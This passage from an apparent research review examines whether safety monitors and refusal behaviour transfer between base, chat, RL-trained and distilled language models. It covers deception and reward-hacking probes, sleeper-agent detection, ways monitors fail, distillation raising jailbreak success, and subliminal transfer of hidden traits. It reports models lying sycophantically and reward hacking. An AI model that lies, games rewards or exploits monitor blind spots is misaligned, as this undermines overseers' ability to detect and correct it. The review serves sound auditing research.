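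A probe trained on a base model can also predict some answers that the chat version refuses to give. Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025), in *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, asked models for contentious numbers, such as the average IQ of people in an occupation. They trained probes to predict a base model's answers from its activations on the neutral text "This document describes" followed by the name of the occupation. They then used these probes to predict the chat version's answers under a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around refusals). For many questions about countries and occupations, the base probe did about as well as one trained on the chat model, but it often did much worse for political figures and invented names. They scored the probes by correlation, which, like AUC, ignores any overall shift in the scores, so the predicted numbers could all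 have been too high.

Deception is harder, partly because post-training can change which lies a truth probe detects. Ying and colleagues trained truth probes separately on base and chat models and tested them on sycophantic lies, in which a model changes its answer to agree with the user. The probes had an AUC of 0.74 in the base versions of Llama 8B and 70B, but only 0.59 and 0.62 in the chat versions. A probe trained on sycophantic lies still worked in the chat models. An auditor who tested a truth probe on sycophantic lies only in the base model would therefore overestimate how well it detects them in the chat model, even after retraining it there.

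A deception probe can also fail while the truth is still readable from the model's activations. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, rewarded models for telling a secret bit (0 or 1) truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. A truth probe trained only on conversations with allies can't distinguish the true bit from the rewarded answer, because the two always match. They are always opposite with a rival, so a probe that had learned the answer would rank every case backwards. In Gemma 2 9B, the probe trained only on allies had an AUC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals. Adding labelled conversations with rivals to its training data raised the AUC to 1.000, which shows the truth was still readable. However, the secret was written in the prompt, and the probe may only have read a stored copy of it.

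Jayabahu cites work by Taufeeque and colleagues in which the average AUC of deception probes outside their training domain fell to 0.376 after reasoning RL. This below-chance score could mean that the model learned to hide the truth, but it could also come from the same ambiguity in the labels. Jayabahu didn't rerun those experiments, so the label explanation remains a possibility.

Retraining a probe isn't always safer than reusing one. Jayabahu gave one Llama-3.1-8B chat model a range of system prompts without changing its weights. Truth probes refitted for each prompt on conversations with allies had AUCs from 0.080 to 1.000 on conversations with rivals, while a single frozen probe stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. The refitted probes had sometimes learned a different property, even though they looked perfect on the kind of data used to train them. If a probe trained on a successor model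 disagrees with a transferred one, the new probe may be wrong.

In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) tested a monitor for reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored, across models fine-tuned from the same starting point. They trained one LoRA version of each model on ordinary instructions and another on examples of reward hacking, then trained a classifier on SAE features to tell the two apart. They applied the classifier to unseen versions whose training data contained 5–90% reward hacking, and compared its classifications with GPT-4o's judgments of the answers. F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms into a score from 0 to 1, ranged from 0.76 to 0.95.

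The monitor clearly transferred between these related models. But it learned to tell which version had written a response rather than whether the response was a hack, so it may partly detect traces of the training data. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues found that narrow fine-tuning leaves strong traces of this kind. A version that had picked up reward hacking during RL might lack them. Tsatsos cites an earlier result with a similar scope, in which directions for detecting sleeper agents worked across agents built from the same base model but not across agents built from different ones.

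### Reusing a dictionary of features

Training an SAE takes far more compute than training a probe, so reusing one would save more. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of this in *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*. They replaced a middle layer's activations in the chat version of Mistral-7B with an SAE's reconstruction of them and measured how much this worsened next-token prediction. An SAE trained on the base model preserved 98.85% of the layer's contribution, and one trained on the chat model preserved 99.01%.

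That measure tends to give high scores because its baseline sets the whole layer to zero, which raises the loss from 1.70 to 10.37. The gap was wider in the share of variance explained, at 61% and 69%. Both figures leave out the fewer than 1% of tokens with unusually large activations, which the base SAE reconstructed badly. Fine-tuning the SAE on 5 million tokens fixed this, compared with the 800 million used to train one from scratch. Transfer failed completely on the first version of Gemma 2B, whose base and chat weights are unusually different.

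An SAE trained on a base model can reconstruct a fine-tuned model's activations well while using largely different features. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, trained SAEs on six base models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. The unexplained variance rose by about 5% when they switched to chat text, and by another 2–3% when they switched to the chat model. On the roughly 13–17% of tokens where the base and chat activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9, the base SAE still reconstructed the chat activations, but only 10–50% of the features active in either model were active in both. Galichin and colleagues call this feature drift, meaning that fine-tuning changes when existing features are active instead of adding new ones.

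Their clearest example is refusal in Gemma 2 2B. They used the base SAE to list the 64 features most specific to harmful requests in the base model, then did the same for the chat model. Only five features were on both lists. Removing a direction built from the chat model's list cut the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%, while removing one built from the base model's list cut it only to about 70%. An auditor who relied on features labelled in the base model to detect harmful requests would mostly be watching the wrong ones in the chat model. Some of the difference may come from formatting, since only the chat model received its usual template.

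RL produces a milder version of the same pattern. In the 2026 study by Du and colleagues, the fixed dictionary's unexplained variance rose only from 52.1% to 53.9%, but the overlap between the features active before and after RL fell to 72%. Reconstruction probably stayed steady partly because the dictionary's training data included every checkpoint.

Fine-tuning an SAE on a changed model doesn't always restore its old features. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) repeatedly trained models on text written by their previous generation, and the SAEs trained beforehand fitted each new generation worse. Fine-tuning the SAEs restored most of their reconstruction quality. But in the Pythia models, probes that used only the top few features, unlike probes that used all of them, still performed worse than they had originally. A monitor built on a few features is therefore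 riskier to reuse than its SAE's reconstruction score suggests.

### Probes that don't depend on a model's coordinates

None of these probes could be transferred directly from R1 to one of its students, because the two models' activations don't share a coordinate system. One way around this is to learn a map between the models' activations. In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) fitted a linear map with an offset between models of different sizes and used it to transfer SAEs.

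*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) transfers probes between models without fitting a map. It uses a few hundred example prompts as anchors and describes each new input by the angles between its activation and the anchors' activations. For example, if two anchors have activations (1, 0) and (0, 1), an input with activation (1, 1) has the relative representation (45°, 45°). If a second model rotates everything by 90 degrees, the anchors move to (0, 1) and (−1, 0) and the input to (−1, 1), but both angles are still 45 degrees. The representation has one number per anchor whatever the model's width, so a probe trained on these angles can run on any model that has processed the same anchors. The angles do change if a second model adds a fixed vector to every activation or stretches one coordinate.

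The main version of the method joins the activations from all layers into one long vector before measuring the angles, which removes the need to match layers. In one test, probes predicted whether a separate safety model would judge a response unsafe. On two sets of prompts, the probes had AUCs of 0.949 and 0.875 on the model they were trained on, and 0.864 and 0.836 on other models. All the models were chat models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Ordinary probes performed at chance when moved between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which have the same width and depth.

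Relative representations also seem to help when a model is updated. Bakker and Louizos fine-tuned two Qwen models with LoRA and QLoRA and found that probes on relative representations kept more of their performance than standard probes did. But they trained these probes on XSTest, the dataset used for the most robust probe in Duan's study, so this was probably an easy test, and one on personal information would have been harder.

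Deception probes can transfer between model families in a similar way. *Rift* (2026) reports AUCs of 0.87 to 0.98 for all six pairings of source and target family. All the lies in that test came from one roleplay template, so the probe may have partly detected the template's phrasing. When the format of the lie also changed, the average AUC was 0.873 even within one family.

Relative representations can also fail without warning. Bakker and Louizos trained probes to predict, from the first 128 tokens of a solution, whether a model would get a mathematics problem right. A probe transferred to GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.52, barely above chance, while one trained on GPT-OSS-20B itself scored about 0.79. The researchers could detect the failure only because they had graded answers from the new model, and a portable probe is supposed to make such labelled data unnecessary.

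## Whether safe behaviour carries over to a related model

A probe can keep detecting harmful requests in a model that has stopped refusing them, so an auditor also has to check how a successor behaves. In the best-controlled comparison, reasoning RL left most of a chat model's safety behaviour intact, while SFT changed much of it. Distillation on harmless text weakened refusal in students from three model families, and some students became less safe even after training on a safe teacher's refusals.

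### SFT and RL on the same chat models

Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, took four safety-trained chat models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters and trained each on mathematics or programming problems, using SFT or GRPO. They tested 15 kinds of behaviour before and after this training, including refusing harmful requests, answering truthfully, agreeing with users who are wrong, and accepting shutdown.

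Averaging over the two subjects gives 60 results, one for each model and behaviour. SFT moved these results by 4.96 percentage points on average and RL by 1.53. In a statistical test with a margin of 5 points, 18 of the 60 results shifted after SFT and 3 after RL. After SFT, 28 results improved and 30 declined, with changes ranging from −26 to +18 points. Averaging over subjects may understate the changes, because a gain after mathematics training can cancel a loss after programming training.

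All three exceptions for RL came from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whose scores on those measures were already unusual before RL. After RL, it resisted more jailbreaks and endorsed fewer stereotypes, but it also made up more facts, much as Yin and colleagues' models made up more tool results.

Part of RL's advantage comes from keeping the model's outputs close to the original's. When Elcock and colleagues added a KL penalty to SFT on two of the models, the average drift on a finer set of measures fell from 4.68 points to 2.29 at the strongest setting. The penalty reversed improvements as well as losses. Stopping SFT early would probably help less, because much of the drift happened near the start of training. In one Qwen model trained on mathematics, instruction following had dropped 7.4 points by the first checkpoint and 11.8 by the last.

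To see whether the internals changed too, the researchers built directions for seven concepts from pairs of contrasting examples. They then measured how far apart the two groups' average activations were, compared with the original model:

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\lVert \mu_{\text{pos}} - \mu_{\text{neg}} \rVert_{\text{tuned}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{pos}} - \mu_{\text{neg}} \rVert_{\text{original}}}$$

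The ratio for refusal in a Qwen model was 0.87 after SFT with a weak penalty, which means that the averages moved 13% closer together. SFT reduced this distance for several concepts, including refusal and power-seeking, while RL left the distances largely unchanged. Across trained checkpoints, the change in distance correlated with the change in behaviour for every concept.

| Concept | Correlation | 95% interval |
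|---|---|---|
| Refusal | +0.81 | 0.54 to 0.92 |
| Self-awareness | +0.81 | 0.60 to 0.93 |
| Stereotypes | +0.69 | 0.38 to 0.88 |
| Accepting correction | +0.65 | 0.29 to 0.85 |
| Coordination with other AIs | +0.57 | 0.19 to 0.82 |
| Sycophancy | −0.78 | −0.91 to −0.49 |
| Power-seeking | −0.95 | −0.98 to −0.88 |

Elcock and colleagues suggest that the two negative correlations may arise because those directions encode the absence of the behaviour, or because the behavioural scores are reversed. The first can't be right, because the distance between two averages is the same whichever group is called positive. Unless the scores are reversed, compression was correlated with better behaviour for these two concepts. An auditor who sees compression would still have to test the model to find out whether its behaviour had improved or worsened.

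The high correlations may also come largely from the contrast between training methods. If RL checkpoints cluster near zero on both measures and SFT checkpoints lie far from it on both, the correlation will be high even if the distances don't distinguish mildly changed SFT models from badly changed ones. A correlation among SFT checkpoints alone would be a better test. One sign that the two measures can diverge is that, in some SFT runs, behaviours such as sycophancy partly recovered later in training while the activations kept moving away from the original model's.

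### Released reasoning models

*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compares publicly released reasoning models with chat models of the same size, and groups the reasoning models by how developers made them. The table gives group averages in percent, except for toxicity, which is scored out of 100.

| Measure | Chat | SFT | RL | Distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
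| Toxicity when continuing a toxic text | 17.7 | 41.9 | 31.4 | 20.3 |
| Stereotyped answers, neutral instructions | 4.9 | 4.5 | 14.4 | 10.5 |
| Stereotyped answers, instructions to ignore policy | 1.8 | 6.9 | 11.2 | 8.8 |
| Correct moral judgments | 59.1 | 25.7 | 53.3 | 52.5 |
| Refusals to give a moral judgment | 0.5 | 82.7 | 15.8 | 32.0 |
| Declining questions about events after training | 24.5 | 77.4 | 16.7 | 8.2 |
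| Leaking personal data despite examples of refusing | 22.4 | 82.7 | – | 5.1 |

No group matched the chat models on everything. The distilled models protected personal data better than the chat models did, but they were more willing to answer questions about events they couldn't know about. On harmful requests, for which Kini and colleagues compared only chat and distilled models, the safety score fell from 80% for the chat models to 20% for the distilled ones.

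The averages are less reliable as a ranking of training methods, because each group contains different models. The chat baselines had low toxicity in the RL group and high toxicity in the SFT group, but the table compares both groups with one overall average. Matching each reasoning model to its own baseline gives an average rise of 21.7 points for RL, 18.0 for SFT and 0.3 for distillation. RL then looks worse than SFT, the reverse of the paper's conclusion. The distillation figure is small because rises of about 11 points in two models were offset by falls of 17 and 5 in the others.

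The rise in stereotyping under neutral instructions comes almost entirely from models with 1.5 billion weights. In the RL group, DeepScaleR-1.5B scored 43%, compared with 16% for its baseline, while the other two models stayed within a point of their baselines. But DeepScaleR-1.5B is an RL-tuned version of R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which already scored 39%, so most of the difference existed before that RL began.

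The reasoning models also often weren't trained from the chat models they are compared with. R1-Distill-Llama-8B, for example, started from Llama's base model and never had Meta's chat training. If it refuses less than Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, distillation may have failed to teach refusal, but it can't have removed refusals learned in chat training. This difference in starting models makes the results easier to reconcile with those of Elcock and colleagues, who applied RL to chat models and found that it changed little.

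Some of the apparent refusals are probably failures to answer "wrong" or "not wrong" in the required form. The smallest SFT model "refused" every moral question at first, but none once the prompt included five worked examples.

Kini and colleagues propose reporting the KL divergence from the chat model as a warning sign. On the toxicity prompts, the 1.5B SFT model had both the highest divergence (474, compared with 357 for the distilled model and 346 for the RL model) and the largest rise in toxicity. However, the divergence is a sum over every token of a response, so a model that writes long reasoning traces can score high even if its final answers have hardly changed.

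### Refusals lost through distillation

A cleaner test of distillation starts with a teacher chat model that already refuses harmful requests. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) distilled larger chat models into smaller ones from the same families, using 15,000 instructions with no harmful content. The students learned from both reference answers and the teacher's token probabilities. Some were trained on text that included the chat template and its special markers, and others on text without them. They tested every student with the template, as users normally would.

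For each student, the table shows the safety test on which it deteriorated most and the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded. The last column gives the cosine similarity between the student's refusal directions before and after distillation.

| Student and test | Before | Trained with template | Trained without | Refusal direction (with / without) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, HarmBench | 12.2 | 39.8 | 29.8 | 0.75 / 0.97 |
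| Gemma 2 2B, SORRY-Bench | 16.0 | 51.4 | 19.2 | 0.53 / 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, HarmBench | 17.7 | 30.8 | 17.8 | 0.54 / 0.99 |

Budathoki and colleagues suggest that chat models learn to associate refusal with the chat template's marker tokens, and that thousands of harmless, helpful answers in the same format weaken this association. This fits Minder and colleagues' finding that much of what is specific to a chat model passes through those tokens.

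The template is only part of the explanation. Training without it partly moved the problem to another format. When the researchers also tested without the template, the share of SORRY-Bench requests that succeeded against the Gemma student rose from 20% to 41%, and it rose for the Llama and Qwen students too. The researchers call the student's template the main driver, but their results don't clearly support this. The Llama student stayed close to its original 12% on HarmBench when only the student or only the teacher used the template, and the largest rise required both to use it.

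In the Llama student trained without the template, the refusal direction barely moved and harmful and harmless prompts were slightly further apart along it than before, but harmful requests succeeded more than twice as often. An auditor who checked only the refusal direction would have missed this. The lower similarities after training with the template are hard to interpret, because the harmless prompts used to define the direction came from the same dataset as the training text. Some of the movement may reflect familiarity with those prompts rather than a change in refusal.

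Ordinary SFT was also harmful. On the same instructions, with the template, it raised the Gemma student's rate to 53%, about as much as distillation did. For Llama on HarmBench, it did less harm than distillation, raising the rate to 22.5%.

Training a model on a safer model's refusals can make it easier to jailbreak, as Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*. They collected responses from OpenAI's o1-mini to about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages and fine-tuned three chat models on them. On a separate multilingual test, jailbreaks succeeded against o1-mini 3.1% of the time. After fine-tuning, the success rate rose from 5.0% to 21.6% for Gemma 2 2B and from 5.7% to 8.3% for Qwen3-8B. The rise for Llama-3-8B, from 12.5% to 13.9%, was within the noise, although that model gave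 more invalid answers.

Zhang and colleagues offer three reasons. The best supported is that many of the teacher's responses (about a third, according to an automated judge) were "boundary" answers, which stay safe while discussing a sensitive subject in some detail. A small student may learn to discuss such subjects without learning where the teacher stops. Removing the boundary answers lowered the success rate for two of the models, though they describe this experiment as preliminary.

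The second reason is that narrow training made the students forget earlier skills, including safety. Their accuracy on GSM8K fell by 5 to 8 points, so they had certainly forgotten some of what they had learned. The third reason, that students magnify the teacher's rare failures, is more speculative because the results don't distinguish it from the other two.

Safety can also decline in a part of the response that a test doesn't score. In *DART*, Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on a teacher's explanations of when it is right to treat demographic groups differently. Accuracy rose from 39% to 68%, partly because the original model often gave no usable answer, but some of the model's explanations became more harmful. When asked whether a Catholic diocese may prefer Catholics when hiring a director of religious education, the original model wrongly but harmlessly said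 no. The distilled model correctly said yes, which a benchmark that graded only the yes or no would have recorded as an improvement, but it added that Catholics have a superior moral understanding.

### Refusal within the reasoning trace

An ordinary chat model has to start refusing or complying from its first word. A reasoning model writes a reasoning trace first, so it could decide whether to refuse before, during or after the trace. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2026) looked for where this decision happens in four models: R1-Distill-Llama-8B, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Qwen3-8B (also distilled) and GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI trained with RL.

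Each model generated five traces for each of 1,946 harmful or borderline prompts, then five final answers from each trace. An automated grader scored each answer from 0 for refusal to 1 for full compliance. Suppose one trace always leads to a score of 0 and another always to 1. The standard deviation is then 0.5 over all answers and zero within each trace, so the trace accounts for all the variation. In all four models, fixing the trace reduced the variation substantially. For GPT-OSS-20B, the standard deviation within a trace was only 0.003.

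By the end of a trace, the model has often written what it is going to do, so this result doesn't show when the outcome was fixed. Yamaguchi and colleagues took 32 prompts per model for which the trace clearly determined the outcome. They cut the traces off after each sentence and let the model continue ten times from each cut. The outcome was mostly fixed early in R1-Distill-Llama-8B, often after one sentence, but developed gradually in GPT-OSS-20B.

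Small differences in the distilled model's opening sentence could reverse the outcome. For one prompt, two openings with nearly the same meaning led to average scores of 0.98 and 0.00. Placing the same two sentences at the start of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's trace gave 1.00 and 0.13. The two distilled models had different base models but were trained on the same R1 samples, so they may have learned the same associations between openings and outcomes. Nobody has yet checked whether R1 has these associations too.

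Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that a student model trained to imitate reasoning traces can learn the form of deliberation without its full function. They warn that safety findings from open distilled models may not carry over to reasoning models trained differently. This warning is relevant to much of the research on reasoning models' internals, including Baek and Tegmark's features and Ward and colleagues' backtracking direction, which were both found in models distilled from R1.

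The comparison between GPT-OSS-20B and R1-Distill-Llama-8B can't establish that distillation causes the difference in their behaviour. GPT-OSS-20B is larger, and OpenAI explicitly trained it to reason about safety policies, whereas DeepSeek documents no safety-specific training for its distilled models. The sentence-by-sentence results also cover only prompts chosen because the reasoning trace affected the response. Many other prompts led to refusal whatever the trace contained.

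### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Besides losing safe behaviour, a student can gain a trait from training data that seems unrelated to that trait. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning.

van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, describe the design and repeat part of it. A developer gives a teacher some trait, such as a love of owls, and has it continue lists of random numbers. A filter removes anything but correctly formatted numbers. A student that starts from the same model then goes through SFT on the lists, while a control student trains on numbers from a teacher without the trait. Asked for its favourite animal, the first student names the teacher's favourite more often than the control does. Cloud and colleagues also studied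 misaligned teachers, and found the effect with computer code and reasoning traces as well as numbers.

They explained it by the shared starting point. In a simplified version of the argument, teacher and student begin with the same weights, and the trait comes from a small change $\Delta$ to the teacher's. On an unrelated input, the two models' outputs differ by about $J\Delta$, where the matrix $J$ records how much each output responds to each weight. A small step of gradient descent that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights in the direction $J^\top J \Delta$. This direction never points away from the teacher's change, because

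$$\Delta^\top (J^\top J \Delta) = \lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

For example, suppose a teacher and a student start as copies of a model with two weights, both at 0, and the second weight controls a liking for owls. The teacher's second weight then rises to 1. On number prompts, the output is the first weight plus half the second, so the teacher outputs 0.5 and the student outputs 0. Training the student to match the teacher's output raises both of its weights, the first twice as fast as the second. The student starts to like owls, though no training example mentioned them. In a model with different starting weights, the second weight might control something else.

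On this account, transfer should require a shared starting model, and Cloud and colleagues found that this was largely true for number sequences. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested the requirement with small base models whose training histories are public. They counted a run as successful if the student gave the target animal a higher probability than any control student did.

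| Teacher and student | Successful runs | Median gain in successful runs (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Every row shows more successes than expected by chance, so a shared starting point isn't necessary. It still makes a very large difference, which the medians understate because they leave out failed runs. Some of the strongest transfers between different Pythia models followed long training that damaged the student's general language ability.

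Larger models show a similar gap. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was told to love cats and wrote a million number sequences. After training on these sequences, a student that started from the same Qwen model named cats in 57–80% of its answers. A Llama student trained on the same sequences named cats in a few percent of its answers, up from none in 1,000. To explain such results, *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that the student learns a steering direction for the trait, parts of which are specific to one model. Traits that the researchers could not induce by steering, such as a preference for raccoons, also did not transfer through the data, which is consistent with this explanation.

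Having different starting models offers less protection when the student learns from the teacher's probabilities. Tang and colleagues also tested this with on-policy distillation, which uses text the student wrote. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings, and in 13 of the 30, a teacher built from another model transmitted it more strongly than one built from the student's own model. The text never mentioned bears, but the teacher ranked bear-related tokens among its ten most likely far more often than an unmodified model did, so the student could learn the preference fairly directly. When the researchers removed animal names from the training loss, transfer fell sharply, and it almost vanished from a smaller Pythia model to a larger one.

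Tang and colleagues cite two studies in which preferences also passed from one model family to another through filtered natural-language text. The models distilled from R1 were trained on this kind of text, so starting from different weights than R1 doesn't rule out hidden transfer from it.

Inspecting the data may not reveal the trait. When van der Weijden and colleagues trained a classifier to tell a panda-loving teacher's number sequences from a control's, its AUC was 0.53, where 0.5 is chance. But a bias too small to detect in one sequence can add up over the 10,000 that a student sees, so this result doesn't quite support their conclusion that no specific number carries the preference. Synthetic sequences that copied only how often the teacher used each number kept 40–92% of the transfer in Tang and colleagues' Pythia models but just 5–36% in OLMo, so the order of the numbers must matter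 more in OLMo.

The effect also varies with the model and the preference. In the replication by van der Weijden and colleagues, it was strong in Qwen, weaker in Gemma and almost absent in Mistral's Ministral. Training on sequences from a teacher model that favoured one politician raised the rate at which Qwen named that politician from 0.06% to 78%. But Qwen became less likely to name elephants, dogs and tigers after training on data from teachers that favoured them.

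Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that subliminal learning depends on LoRA fine-tuning. In their Qwen experiments, the effect was strongest when LoRA's added matrices were intermediate in size and disappeared when they trained every weight. Tang and colleagues have since produced it in a small Pythia model without LoRA, so LoRA isn't essential, though it may matter a lot in chat models.

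Nief and colleagues also found that the trait can depend on the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. One Qwen student named wolves in 50% of its answers under the system prompt used in its training, but in 13% without a system prompt, close to the original model's 9%. An auditor who tested that student without the system prompt would have found little sign of the trait.
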